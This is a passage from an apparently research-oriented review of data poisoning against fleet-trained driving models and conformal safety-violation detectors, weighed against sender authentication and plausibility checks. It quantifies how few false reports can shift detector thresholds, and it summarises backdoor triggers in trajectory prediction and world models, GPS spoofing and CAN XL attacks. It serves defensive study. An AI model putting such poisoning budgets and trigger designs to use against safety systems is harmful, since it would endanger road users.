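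The same limit applies in general. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, prove that in large samples an attacker can push the threshold arbitrarily high once the false share reaches the target error rate, but not before. The proof assumes that honest errors have no fixed maximum. In an artificial test with a 10% target, the damage rose steeply as the false share approached 10%. On a dataset of abalone measurements, less extreme contamination, such as added noise, did less harm than the worst case over most of the range tested. None of the data came from driving.

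With this detector, an attacker can cause missed violations much more easily than false alarms, because lowering the threshold is much harder than raising it. If the attacker reports perfect forecasts instead of terrible ones, 49 false scores raise the false-alarm rate only from 5% to about 5.3%, and doubling it to 10% takes around 500.

Luo and colleagues instead set the threshold from unsafe cases only, which limits missed violations rather than false alarms. Their system stores the forecast distances from past situations that turned out to be unsafe, and warns the driver unless a new forecast distance is larger than about 95% of them. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, 50 to 70 unsafe cases were enough to keep misses within the proven limit, with false alarms well below 1%.

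An attacker trying to make this system miss violations must report unsafe situations in which the model had already forecast a tiny gap. Such reports would have to make up about half of the stored cases to double the miss rate. Causing false alarms is far easier. With 50 stored cases, three false reports of dangers that the model had not predicted at all would make the system warn almost constantly.

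### When the system rejects extreme scores

Discarding errors that are too large to be plausible caps the threshold only if the rejection limit is fixed. Suppose the threshold is 3 metres and the system rejects any score more than 1 metre above it. The attacker's 50 false scores must now be just under 4 metres, and they raise the threshold to nearly 4 metres. A fixed limit would stop the attack there. But a learner that has to adapt to new roads needs a limit that moves with the threshold, so the next 50 false scores can be just under 5 metres. The attacker can then keep raising the threshold gradually, as described earlier for an averaging learner.

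An attacker who never fills more than 49 of the window's 1,000 places can't lift the threshold above the largest honest score, however long they keep trying. A stricter rule that rejects every score above the threshold makes false alarms more common over time, even without an attacker. It discards the largest honest errors too, so the threshold keeps falling as the window refills.

Other systems adjust the threshold a little after each case instead of sorting a window. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, study what false feedback does to the usual rule,

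rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + η(eₜ − α),

where r is the threshold, η is the step size, and e is 1 if the latest error exceeded the threshold and 0 if it did not. With a 5% target, a reported excess raises the threshold by 0.95η and any other report lowers it by 0.05η. One false report of an excess therefore cancels 19 reports of normal errors. If 2% of all reports are false excesses, the threshold settles where about 3.1% of honest cases exceed it, as in the table. Above 5%, it climbs without end. The attacker never needs an extreme score here, because the rule uses only whether an error exceeded the threshold and ignores by how much.

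Wang and colleagues tested the rule on image classification with a 10% target and randomly reversed some of the feedback. The more often they reversed it, the further the threshold rose above the correct level, which in a detector would mean more missed violations. They propose two repairs. One ignores impossible feedback, such as a reported excess when the threshold is already above the largest possible error. This stops the threshold from rising indefinitely, but a persistent attacker can still hold it near the top, where the detector flags almost nothing. The other repair sometimes deliberately sets the threshold to an extreme, where the correct feedback is known in advance, so that the system can measure how much of the feedback it receives is false. In a car, this would disable the alarm for some checks, unless a second copy of the detector ran these tests in the background.

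*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) and *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) aim for certified thresholds, which allow in advance for the worst effect a limited amount of false data could have.

### Experiments on poisoned driving models

The thresholds above are simple enough to analyse mathematically. For the large models that forecast traffic or recognise objects, the evidence comes from experiments, most of which plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden response that the model learns from poisoned training data and produces only when a chosen trigger appears.

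*IMPOSITION* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) describes an early attack on trajectory prediction that uses normal driving as the trigger. Without access to the victim's model, the attacker adds a rare combination of ordinary manoeuvres by several cars to part of the training data. Later, the attacker's cars repeat the combination near an automated vehicle. The model might then forecast that the car ahead is about to brake hard, which would make the vehicle brake for no reason.

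Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2024) give a better idea of how much data such an attack needs in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*. They altered 10% or 30% of the training scenes from nuScenes to pair a trigger with a false future in which the target car brakes. They then measured how far the model's forecasts were from that false path when the trigger was present. For comparison, the clean model's forecasts were off by 3.5 metres on average in ordinary traffic.

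Simple triggers worked poorly when only 10% of the data was altered. With a trigger car 25 metres ahead, the forecasts were 5.6 metres from the attacker's path at 10% and about 3.4 metres at 30%. Such triggers also raised the error on ordinary traffic to 3.9 metres, which might make a developer suspicious. A braking car worked even less well, with forecasts more than 6.4 metres from the attacker's path at 10%. Messaoud and colleagues nevertheless report that the model is vulnerable with only 5% of the data altered, and they consider triggers that combine several features the most serious threat. The trigger car can even be behind the target, where it should hardly affect what the target does next.

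As in the earlier examples, wrongly predicting that a car will brake delays the alarm if that car is approaching from behind, and may cause a false alarm if it is in front.

Poisoning can also make a model fail to recognise an object. Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, trained a classifier on 3,000 three-dimensional shapes of two kinds, stored as clouds of points like those a lidar records. To poison the data, they randomly removed half the points from some training shapes of one kind but left the labels correct. They then tested the classifier on 600 intact shapes. With 10% of the data poisoned, the extra misses came to 1.2% of the test shapes, and with 40% poisoned, 5.8%.

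The damage was greater when a generative model learned from the poisoned shapes and then produced synthetic ones for training. The extra misses rose to 6.4% at the lower share and 17.6% at the higher. Developers often enlarge small datasets this way, and some earlier studies had found that it helps to clean them. Only half of the test shapes were of the kind under attack, so these figures understate the effect on that kind, where misses increased by about 35 percentage points in the worst case. However, the shapes came from computer-aided design files, while real lidar scans of a road are sparser and show objects partly blocked by others.

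The closest example to an attack on a safety-violation detector is *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026), which targets a video world model. This model predicts the next frames of a driving scene so that a second model can choose a path. The attack inserts an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into four frames of a video and leaves the next four, which have no rider, unchanged. From such clips, the world model learned to predict that this rider disappears. The attack did not alter the path-choosing model's training data.

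| Share of poisoned clips | Rider missing from all predicted frames | Unsafe path chosen | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

An unsafe path here is one that continues ahead when the car should slow down or yield. Performance on clips without the rider did not get worse, so a developer who tested only those would find nothing wrong. At the higher share, a rider in blue still produced both failures in 24.6% of cases, and a yellow bicycle did in 31.4%, so the effect spread somewhat beyond the chosen trigger. The percentages may be imprecise, since the appendix lists only 14 attack clips for validation at the lower share and 28 at the higher. A detector that checks only the predicted frames for a conflict would miss this rider, but one that also checks the current camera image could still detect the danger.

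In all these experiments, the developers train the model offline and do not update it after deployment. The results therefore show that poisoned data can produce the harmful behaviour, but not how much false data it would take in a model that learns online. Lazrag and colleagues made 20 passes through the training data, as did Shuai and colleagues for their fully trained models, whereas an online learner may use each report only once. Clean data that arrives later may also gradually remove the backdoor. But an attacker on an online system can see whether the attack is working and send more data. Nobody has measured which of these effects is stronger in driving models.

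### The experiment that is missing

A complete test would feed false trajectories into a fleet's shared data, let an online learner update from them, and count the violations that a detector then misses in moving cars. No published experiment appears to do all of this, even in simulation. The poisoning studies show only that the model produces a wrong forecast or path, and the studies that trace the effects of false data through to a crash don't include online learning.

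*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) is the closest study to this case, although its attack changes only what the car perceives at the time, not the model. It feeds false shared sensor data to a car in the CARLA driving simulator, and the car reacts to what it receives at every step. In ten scenarios, the attack made a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane appear to be outside it. The car braked late in four of them, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h with a tenth of a second left.

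*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) traces false radio messages through a simulated network to the commands that vehicles carry out. False messages about speed and movement along the road raised the number of collisions from 66 to 105, and the study linked 17 of the 105 to the attack. A combined attack left the total at 66, although the study linked seven of those collisions to it. Because an attack can change which cars crash without changing the total, a future test of poisoning should trace individual failures as well as compare crash totals.

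Some evidence supports each step from false data to a missed violation, but nobody has shown how much of the effect carries over from one step to the next. A forecast that is wrong by a few metres may delay an alarm by only a fraction of a second, and the car's own sensors may then detect the danger.

### Why false alarms matter too

Luo and colleagues give false alarms a lower priority than missed violations, because an unnecessary warning may only be an inconvenience. That is reasonable for a warning light, but less so for a system that brakes. In another set of simulations in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, the attack made the car brake needlessly on nine of twelve clear roads. The car lost an average of 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second, so a driver following closely could easily hit it.

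A poisoned forecasting model can cause almost constant false alarms even when the alarm threshold is set using honest data. Luo and colleagues showed this effect without an attacker, in a system that warns when a robot arm is about to drop an object. When they replaced the model's predictions with random numbers, the rate of missed failures stayed within the proven limit only because the system warned nearly all the time, including in 90% to 95% of the cases where nothing was wrong.

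People don't tolerate repeated false alarms for long. A driver may turn the warnings off, and a fleet operator may disable automatic braking until an engineer finds the fault. Every violation then goes undetected, so an attacker who can only cause false alarms may still succeed. This attack is also easier, because the false data doesn't have to make danger look safe.

The other response is to make the detector less sensitive. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), which sets its warnings by the same ranking formula, notes that a stricter limit on misses can increase false alarms. Designers of a car's detector have strong reasons to allow more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, since a detector that checks ten times a second with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. But when the threshold is set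 from safe driving, the target false-alarm rate is also the share of the data an attacker must falsify to control the threshold. If an engineer cuts that rate to 0.1% and stores 10,000 scores, the attacker needs to supply only ten of them.

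## The case for authenticating the sender

An attacker who needs only ten false scores among 10,000 can easily supply them if the cloud accepts data from anyone. If the cloud rejects any report without a valid signature from a registered vehicle, the attacker must take over a genuine device or manipulate what its sensors detect, which is much harder.

The main advantage of authenticating the sender is that it works however realistic the false data is. A plausibility check has to tell a false trajectory from a real one, which gets harder as attackers improve. A signature check rejects any unsigned trajectory before a model learns from it. Authentication also helps the other defences. The averaging learner described earlier is safe only while the attacker's share of the data stays small, and nothing in the learner limits that share. Requiring a registered device for every sender can limit it,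 as long as one attacker can't control many devices or identities.

Much official work on vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, which connects vehicles, roadside units and other road users, starts from this view. The US Department of Transportation supported the design of a national credential system, and its *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS)* explains how the system works. The European Commission publishes the lists of certificate authorities that vehicles in the EU's system should trust. Industry groups, such as the 5GAA association of carmakers and telecoms companies, build on the same idea. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) covers certificates for both direct radio and mobile networks.

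Deployment lags behind the plans. *Operation of Public Key Infrastructures* (Wille, Skytterholm and Meland, 2025), a report for European road authorities, found that few such systems were in operation, with Austria and Germany ahead of other countries. It also found that the transport sector was short of specialists who could run one.

### From enrolment to revocation

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail the US design, in which each car broadcasts its position, speed and recent path up to ten times a second and signs every message.

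In the first step, enrolment, the system confirms that a car's radio unit is of an approved type, and an enrolment authority then gives the unit a long-term certificate. The car never attaches this certificate to its broadcasts and presents it only to request the certificates it will use on the road.

Those certificates are short-lived because anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow a car that always used the same one. Each car gets at least 20 certificates a week, none of which identifies the car or its owner, and might switch between them every five minutes. Brecht and colleagues rejected an earlier scheme with a separate certificate for every five minutes of the year, because a car would have needed 105,120 of them and used very few. But under their scheme, someone who takes over one car gets 20 valid identities at once. For 300 million vehicles, the system would issue about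 300 billion certificates a year.

The system also has to stop its own staff from tracking drivers. One organisation knows which car requested certificates but can't read them, while another creates the certificates without knowing which car will get them. At least two organisations would have to collude to track a car.

To sign a message, the car computes a short digest of the message and certificate together, then signs it with a private key that only the car holds. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key, which is in the certificate. The check fails if anyone has altered the message. The receiver also confirms that the certificate is still valid, that a trusted authority issued it, and that it does not belong to a revoked car.

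Suppose a car broadcasts a position three metres to the left of its true one, so that it seems to be in the oncoming lane. Drivers coming the other way get false collision warnings. Their cars store the suspicious messages and send them, with the certificates, to a misbehaviour authority. Because the offending car keeps changing certificates, the reports may seem to concern several cars. The authority can ask the organisations that helped create the certificates whether two certificates belong to the same device, and they need only answer yes or no.

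If the authority revokes the car, it publishes a pair of secret numbers that let every receiver work out the identifiers of that car's current and future certificates. One entry on the revocation list can therefore cancel three years' supply, or 3,120 certificates. A list of 10,000 cars takes up about 400 kilobytes. The authority also has the car's enrolment certificate blocked, so the car can't get new certificates.

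European cars also use short-lived certificates for routine messages. EU policy requires this, according to ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for transport systems. Revocation works differently in Europe. Under the standard from ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, a revoked car can't get new certificates, and the ones it already has are left to expire.

### Authenticating uploads to the cloud

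A car that uploads to its manufacturer's cloud is easier to authenticate because it doesn't need to hide its identity from the receiver. Typically, the car and the server open an encrypted connection and prove their identities to each other. The server presents a certificate, and the car signs part of the opening exchange with a private key installed at the factory. The server can then identify the sending car, and nobody in between can alter the data or pass off a recorded upload as a new one.

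Excluding a car is also simpler, because the operator can block it by changing one record in its own database instead of distributing a list to millions of receivers. If the operator labels each stored report with its sender, it can later find and delete everything a bad sender contributed, then retrain the model. An operator that removes all such labels to protect privacy loses this ability.

None of this helps if an attacker can copy the car's private key. Secure hardware, either a separate chip or a protected part of the main processor, stores the key and signs data on request without revealing the key. An attacker who takes over the car's main computer can then have false data signed only while in control of the car, rather than continuing from anywhere with a copied key. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Protection Profile Vehicle C-ITS station* (2026) sets security requirements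 for evaluating a vehicle's communication unit.

Remote attestation also lets the server check the car's software. When the software starts, the secure hardware calculates and signs a digest of it, and the server compares this with the digests of approved versions. If someone has modified the upload program, the digests don't match and the server can refuse the data. In *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials*, Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues (2024) consider this check essential when a car with such hardware enrols. However, a check at enrolment can't reveal a later break-in, and even a check at every start can miss an attacker who exploits a bug in approved software while it is running.

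### What the rules require of manufacturers

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, makes approval of a new vehicle type depend on cybersecurity. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for the processes it uses to manage cyber risks. It must assess every threat listed in an annex, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test those protections before approval. It must also monitor vehicles on the road for attacks and report the results at least once a year.

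The annex lists several ways of sending false data, including impersonating another vehicle, spoofing satellite signals and sending malicious radio messages. For these, the regulation requires the vehicle to verify "the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives". It also requires security controls for stored keys, and gives hardware security modules as an example.

These measures protect the car when it receives data, but someone who poisons a shared model sends the bad data to the cloud. The annex lists dishonest staff, break-ins, outages and lost or leaked data as threats to manufacturers' servers. It does not list false reports from properly registered cars, or mention training data or learned models. The nearest entry is the falsification of a vehicle's driving data, such as its speed or direction. For this threat, UNECE requires access controls and adds that comparing data from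 different sources could help, which would check the content of the data rather than the sender's identity.

Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an approval authority could ask how a company protects a model that learns from its fleet, although the text doesn't require the authority to ask.

ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, has the same gap. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval body, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026) that the regulation's requirements map closely to the standard's. Under the standard, engineers identify what needs protection, work out how someone could attack it, rate the harm and the difficulty of the attack, and decide what to do. The standard sets out this method rather than a list of attacks, so it covers poisoned fleet data only if the manufacturer's analysis does.

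Regulation 155 now applies fully to new types of car, lorry and trailer. For types approved before July 2024, a manufacturer could avoid the certificate by showing that it had adequately considered cybersecurity during development. Motorcycles and similar vehicles keep that option until July 2029. Regulators have not settled what happens when production ends. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request to the UN working party to clarify the legal basis for duties that continue after that point, citing Regulation 155 as one example. This matters for shared learning because a car may keep uploading data for many years after production of its type ends. The Dutch proposal of October 2026 would address poisoning more directly, since it covers a manufacturer's control of the data its AI uses.

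### A valid signature on false data

The main objection to relying on authentication is that a signature proves who sent a message, not that the message is true. Satellite positioning is the clearest example. Pham and Xiong (2020), in *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques*, point out that GPS signals contain nothing that directly authenticates their source. An attacker who spoofs these signals can make a car report a false position, poisoning the data without stealing a key or touching the car. The secure hardware signs the report as usual, and attestation finds nothing wrong because nobody has changed the software.

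The other difficulty is that a compromised vehicle keeps its valid certificate until someone notices the compromise. The attacker may not need to control the computer that signs the reports. Computers in a car exchange data over an internal network, usually a controller area network (CAN). Messages in the original version of CAN have no field that authenticates the sender, as Pham and Xiong note, so one compromised computer can send false data to all the others.

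A newer version, CAN XL, carries more data and adds security features, but its basic rules are also vulnerable. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws in the new standards. The researchers confirmed them in commercial hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test network modeled on a vehicle's. An attacker who had compromised a single computer could replace other computers' messages with false ones or force a chosen computer off the network. Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar ones on the original CAN.

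Suppose the unit that signs a car's reports gets its speed readings over such a network. An attacker elsewhere on the network could replace a reading of 90 km/h with one of 60, and the unit would sign the false value. Its key would still be secret and its software would still pass attestation.

The study doesn't show how likely this is. The attacker must first gain control of a computer inside the car, and the researchers did not find a way to do that through CAN XL. Few production vehicles use the new standard yet, so there is time to change it. The researchers proposed new rules that would prevent several of the attacks, and recommended authenticating messages inside the car. Authentication would stop one computer from impersonating another, but false readings from a sensor that had been fooled would still pass the check.

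Supporters of authentication accept that a message with a valid signature can be false. Brecht and colleagues list such messages among the attacks that their system must withstand. They worried mainly that drivers would switch the system off after too many false warnings. They saw no direct danger to life because the system could only warn drivers, not control the car. That reasoning doesn't apply to a car that brakes by itself or to a model that learns from the messages.

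### How quickly a bad sender can be removed

Defenders of authentication reply that knowing who sent a report lets a cloud service exclude attackers and hold them accountable. When the service finds a false report, it can block the device that sent it, examine everything else the device sent and perhaps trace the person responsible. The attacker then needs another device. If the sender is anonymous, the service can delete the report, but the attacker can immediately send another. This argument is persuasive for compromised cars but weaker for spoofed satellite signals, because blocking a car that passed a spoofing transmitter punishes an honest owner and doesn't stop the attacker from deceiving the next car.

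The harm an attacker can do before being excluded depends on how quickly revocation works. Under the European approach, a car can keep sending valid messages until its last certificate expires. If that takes a week and the car drives for an hour a day, it can broadcast about 252,000 more messages. In the US design, a receiver rejects a revoked car only after getting the new revocation list, and as Scopelliti and colleagues point out, there is no upper limit on how long that takes. Brecht and colleagues cite a simulation in which a list sent from one roadside unit spread across the Zurich area within a few hours as cars passed it to one another.

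Scopelliti and colleagues designed a faster method that depends on secure hardware in every car. A central authority regularly broadcasts the time and a list of newly revoked certificates. If a car's secure hardware finds one of its own certificates on the list, it stops signing. An attacker who controls the rest of the car can withhold these broadcasts from the hardware, but the hardware's clock then stops, because it gets the time only from the broadcasts, and other cars soon reject its messages as too old. If cars accept messages up to 30 seconds old and their own clocks can be up to 30 seconds slow, a revoked car can deceive them for at most 60 seconds.

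In a simulation with 400 vehicles, a tenth of them malicious, only a fifth of the broadcasts arrived without delay. The median time to revocation was 17 seconds for cars that passed on the broadcasts and 32 seconds for those that withheld them to avoid revocation. No one appears to have published revocation times measured on real roads.

Even a minute may be too long for a model that learns online, because a car sending ten messages a second can send 600 in that time. If an averaging learner with a window of 1,000 treated each message as a data point and received nothing else, the 600 messages would move its average by 0.6 radii, or 0.3 seconds in the motorway example. A cloud service can reduce this risk by limiting how much any one car contributes.

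Excluding a sender also doesn't repair a model that has already learned from its false data. To repair it, the operator has to find the sender's earlier reports and retrain without them, or restore an older version of the model. The US design makes those reports hard to find for a service that learns from broadcast messages. It protects drivers' privacy by publishing numbers that do not identify certificates from before the revocation period, so the service can't use them to find older false reports from the same car.

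The simulation also starts timing only when the authority decides to revoke a car, so its times leave out how long it takes someone to notice that the car is sending false data. When a car sends false radio messages, nearby drivers may get a warning that makes no sense, and their cars can report it. Nearby cars do not receive the trajectories that a car uploads to the cloud, and a false trajectory that describes calm driving would not trigger a warning anyway. The cloud service therefore has to detect from the data itself that a correctly signed report is false.

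## The case for checking each report against other evidence

A cloud service can often tell that a correctly signed report is false by comparing it with physical limits, past traffic and other cars' sensor data. Suppose an attacker reports 90 km/h on a motorway exit that drivers take at 60. If the bend has a radius of 80 metres, a car at 90 km/h would need a sideways acceleration of 7.8 m/s², which is more than twice as much as at 60 and close to the limit of grip for an ordinary car on a dry road. Past records of the exit would contain almost no speeds that high. If another car was 20 metres behind the reported position, its camera and radar would have recorded either a slower car or an empty lane.

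To pass every check, an attacker must invent a trajectory that obeys physics, follows the road, resembles ordinary driving and agrees with what nearby vehicles recorded, without seeing most of those recordings. The more closely a false trajectory resembles real driving, the less it can mislead the model. Unlike a signature, a content check works whatever the source of the false data, including a broken sensor.

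### Physical plausibility checks

The simplest checks need only the report and a map. Software first rejects impossible values, such as a speed of 400 km/h, and then compares successive reports. A car that travels at 25 metres per second and sends ten messages a second should move 2.5 metres between messages, and its speed should change no faster than its engine and brakes allow. Finally, the software checks that the car is on a road and does not overlap another vehicle.

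These checks need some tolerance. *Anomaly Detection Against GPS Spoofing Attacks on Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2023) puts the accuracy of a commercial satellite receiver at about a metre, which is 40% of the distance between two messages in this example. A strict limit would often reject genuine reports. The software therefore has to allow for the error or average over a longer period, and either choice could let small falsehoods through.

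A receiver of radio messages can also estimate the sender's position from the signal's strength and direction. But signals bounce off other vehicles, which makes the estimate inaccurate, and an upload reaches the cloud without this signal information.

Researchers often test detectors on VeReMi, the dataset that Wang and Yan used for their trajectory predictor. It was made in 2018 from simulated traffic in Luxembourg. Each log contains the messages that one vehicle received, and a separate record shows which were false. In the original version, attackers falsify only their positions, and most of the five attacks are easy to catch. A random position jumps around between messages, and a constant one stays fixed even though the reported speed implies that it should change. A constant offset is harder to catch because the false positions move just as the real car does, but it tends to put the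 car off the road or on top of another one.

In VeReMi's five attacks, the attacker never fits the false positions to the surrounding traffic or keeps the errors small enough to pass as sensor noise. A later extension added sensor errors and more attacks, including replayed data and Sybil attacks, but these also target live traffic rather than what a model learns. VeReMi also doesn't cover attacks on the detector's training, which matter if vehicles train the detector together by federated learning.

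A careful attacker can design false data to stay within physical limits. In the studies of traffic signals and roundabouts below, the researchers generated false trajectories that stay within set limits on speed and acceleration, so simple physical checks would accept nearly all of them.

### Comparison with ordinary driving

Drivers would never choose most of the trajectories that are physically possible. For example, a car can brake to a halt on an empty road 200 metres before a green light, but people rarely do this. Attackers on traffic signals need to report this sort of behaviour. Some experimental signal controllers set the length of the green light from the positions and speeds that approaching cars report. An attacker can report a slow car that will arrive late, so that the controller extends the green for it. They can also report a stationary car far back from the junction, which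 looks like the end of a long queue. Both false reports make the controller choose poor timings, which increases the total delay at the junction.

Huang, Feng and Liu (2021), in *A data-driven method for falsified vehicle trajectory identification by anomaly detection*, built a detector for such trajectories. They adapted a method from language processing called embedding, which represents each word by a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. Their detector works in four steps:

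1. Ten times a second, the software records each car's speed, its distance from the reporting car ahead, and the difference in speed between the two. It rounds these values and combines them into one of 3,718 possible "words".
2. A small neural network learns a list of 20 numbers for each word from ten hours of normal traffic. Words get similar lists if they follow each other in one car's trajectory or describe neighbouring cars at the same moment.
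3. For each pair of cars, the software measures how far apart their lists are and averages the result over the time when both cars were sending data.
4. It merges similar trajectories into clusters until the remaining clusters are too far apart, and treats every trajectory outside the largest cluster as false.

After training, a car standing still in a queue and one moving freely at 15 metres per second had similar lists, because the two states often appear next to each other as a queue clears. A detector that only compared speeds would have measured a large difference between them.

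Huang and colleagues tested the method in a traffic simulator. In each test, they tried to insert one false trajectory in each of 300 signal cycles. Each false car followed the car ahead as normally as its goal allowed. For comparison, they generated false cars that drove without a goal.

| Share of cars that send reports | Late-arrival attack detected | False-queue attack detected | False car with no goal detected | Honest trajectories flagged |
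|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.3% | 100% | 9.1% | 0.4–1.0% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 100% | 48.8% | 3.1–3.6% |
| 25% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 61.2% | 8.1–8.5% |

The first two attacks support the idea that a harmful purpose makes a trajectory look odd. The results for false cars without a purpose are harder to interpret. The detector catches more of them when fewer cars send reports, because the training data then contains few examples of one reporting car closely following another, and a false car that does so stands out. The higher detection rates therefore don't indicate a better detector. The false cars also followed a different mathematical model of driving from the simulator's, and the detector sometimes picked up this difference, which would not be there if an attacker copied real drivers.

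Whether clustering would detect poisoning depends on where the harmful trajectory falls between these cases. Deceiving a signal controller requires a trajectory in which a car stops or crawls for no reason. Teaching a model that drivers brake slightly early at one spot requires a much smaller deviation from normal driving. The experiment provides little evidence about whether clustering would detect that, and even less about whether it would detect attackers who adapt to it.

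The method also depends on authentication. It treats the largest cluster as normal, so it works only if most trajectories are genuine. Huang and colleagues justify this assumption by citing the US credential system, which makes it expensive for an attacker to acquire many valid senders.

In *WIP*, a report on work in progress, Ying, Feng and colleagues (2024) wanted a detector that would also recognise attacks missing from its training data. They trained classifiers on normal trajectories, the late-arrival attack at a signal, and a satellite-spoofing attack in which the reported position drifts out of its lane at an accelerating rate. The classifiers' only inputs were summary features, such as average speed and how sharply the heading changed.

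A support vector machine, which separates two classes by a boundary, correctly classified 97.70% of 348 test trajectories. It missed one of 145 false trajectories and flagged seven of 203 honest ones. Two other classifiers made no errors using only average speed and the variation in the rate of turning, so the test was probably easy. All the data came from one simulated road. The three classifiers also caught all 2,957 false trajectories from six attacks that they had not trained on, but these attacks included random positions, high acceleration and unusually low speed, which are about as crude as the attacks in VeReMi.

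The classifiers run only on complete trajectories, which is too late to stop a false collision warning. The delay is acceptable for training data because the cloud can hold the data back until the check is finished.

### Detection before a warning at a Michigan roundabout

A live warning system has much less time. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection on Intersection Movement Assist using One-Class Classification* (Ying, Feng and colleagues, 2023) studies a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that had 69 crashes in 2021, 66 of them between a car on the roundabout and one entering it. Intersection movement assist can use the reported position of the car on the roundabout to warn the entering driver. The attack makes a car in the inner lane appear to move into the outer one, so the entering driver gets a false collision warning.

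The researchers had 2,564 real trajectories from cameras and radars at the roundabout and generated 490 false ones for the test. They trained a neural network on 40% of the real trajectories and on random artificial points that represented everything other than normal driving. The training data included no attacks. In the live test, the network checked each trajectory every 0.4 seconds and raised an alarm after two abnormal results in a row.

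It caught all 314 attacks in that test and flagged 14 of 1,539 honest trajectories, or 0.91%. On average, it detected an attack after 1.6 seconds, half a second before the false warning would have appeared. No driver could react in half a second, but software could suppress the warning in that time.

However, the live test required trajectories at least five time steps long, so it left out the quickest attacks. When Ying and colleagues ran the detector on complete trajectories, including those of the quickest attacks, it missed two of 490 attacks. One of the two had succeeded in a single time step, which left almost nothing to examine. Ying and colleagues also chose the detector's features using scores on a test set, which may have made the results look somewhat better than they would at a new site.

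Yang and colleagues used the same roundabout to test a detector that predicts what a normal driver would do. It estimates from recorded trajectories how drivers trade off aims such as smoothness and progress. It then calculates the path such a driver would take in the current situation and measures how far the reported path is from that path. The method needs far fewer recorded trajectories than most learned detectors. It caught nearly all the attacks in time, at the roundabout and on a second set of real driving data in which the attacker tried to steer an automated car off the road. Its final classifier, unlike the one trained only on normal driving, needs examples of attacks.

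All these detectors have to learn what ordinary driving is, which is a weakness if they keep learning it from the reports they are meant to check. An attacker could then gradually shift what they treat as ordinary, as with the averaging learner described earlier. The Michigan researchers avoided this problem because their examples of normal driving came from the roundabout's own cameras and radars. An operator could do the same at a few hundred sites, but hardly on every road.

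### Comparison among vehicles that see the same place

Comparing reports from different vehicles can expose a false one without any standard of normal driving. If one car reports a lorry at a junction and another has a clear view of the same spot and sees none, at least one of them is wrong. *Secure Estimation and Attack Isolation for Connected and Automated Driving* (2021) describes a cloud algorithm that uses such overlaps. It combines sensor reports from many vehicles to estimate each vehicle's position and motion, and then identifies the malicious vehicles. The estimate is reliable only while the number of false reports is small enough.

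*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed test of using nearby vehicles to check a report. In shared perception, nearby vehicles exchange what their sensors detect so that each can see round corners and behind lorries. They can share raw lidar points, feature maps (the intermediate output of a neural network), or just boxes around detected objects. The attacker controls one participating vehicle with valid credentials and tries to make an object appear or disappear in another vehicle's view.

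False boxes are very easy to send, so the study focused on the other two formats. For lidar points, the attacker calculates where the laser beams would have hit an imaginary car and substitutes those points for the real ones. To hide a real car, the attacker covers it with the points of an odd shape that the detection software fails to recognise. For feature maps, the attacker adjusts the numbers directly, using a copy of the shared model. In both cases the attacker prepares the false data one frame ahead, so it arrives without visible delay.

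In 300 simulated scenarios for each goal, these attacks succeeded between 86% and 99.3% of the time. The standard for planting a fake object was generous, since any overlap between the detected object and the intended place counted as success. When vehicles shared only boxes, attempts to hide an object succeeded just 0.3% of the time, because any honest vehicle that saw the object still reported it.

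The researchers also recorded data from three cars at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle testing in Michigan, and ran the attack and Baidu's Apollo driving software on eight dangerous situations from the recordings. In one, the victim was turning right on a green light. With shared lidar points, the attacker made a non-existent car appear across the victim's path in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped for it. In another, the victim was pulling out of a parking space and the attacker hid a car coming from behind. The car became visible again only in the last five frames, too late for Apollo to avoid a collision.

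Their defence has each vehicle share a second, simpler description of the scene, called an occupancy map. The vehicle removes the ground from its lidar data and groups the remaining points into objects. It marks the space under each object as occupied, the space its lasers crossed without hitting anything as free, and the rest as unknown. The map takes up about 10 kilobytes. A receiving vehicle moves the objects in each map to account for the map's age, and looks for places that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied. It then merges the maps, giving priority to its own, and compares the result with the objects detected by shared perception. A detected car in free space is probably fake, and an occupied space without a detected object may contain a hidden one.

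Zhang and colleagues report detecting 91.5% of attacks with under 3% false positives, but their breakdown by type of attack gives 81% to 84%. The whole check took 92 milliseconds, just within one lidar cycle. In the Mcity situations, the check raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking.

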